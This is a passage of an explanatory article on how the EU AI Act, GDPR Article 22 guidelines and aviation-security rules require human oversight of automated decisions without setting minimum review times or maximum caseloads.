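Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), override the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

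Neither article sets a minimum review time or a maximum caseload. Article 14 sets a minimum number of reviewers only for systems that identify people at a distance from biometric data such as their faces. At least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions, but they could meet this requirement even if they rushed. A regulator could argue that nobody can oversee a system "effectively" in one second per decision, but the Act sets no numerical limit, and neither does FSIS's 2026 definition of maximum line speed.

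These obligations don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 delayed the start for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. These systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The trade association Leaseurope gives August 2, 2028 as the date for high-risk systems built into other products.

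In Europe, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation already restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Under guidelines that the EU's data-protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company can't avoid this restriction by having an employee approve whatever the computer proposes. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

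The guidelines don't specify a pace or caseload either. Like California's law on insurance denials, they set only an indirect minimum. They also advise companies to record at what stage people are involved, and how much. A regulator could ask for caseloads and review times as part of that record.

Under EU aviation-security rules, an airport screener should normally watch X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes without a break, and must then spend at least ten minutes away from them. This rule doesn't limit how many bags may pass in those 20 minutes.
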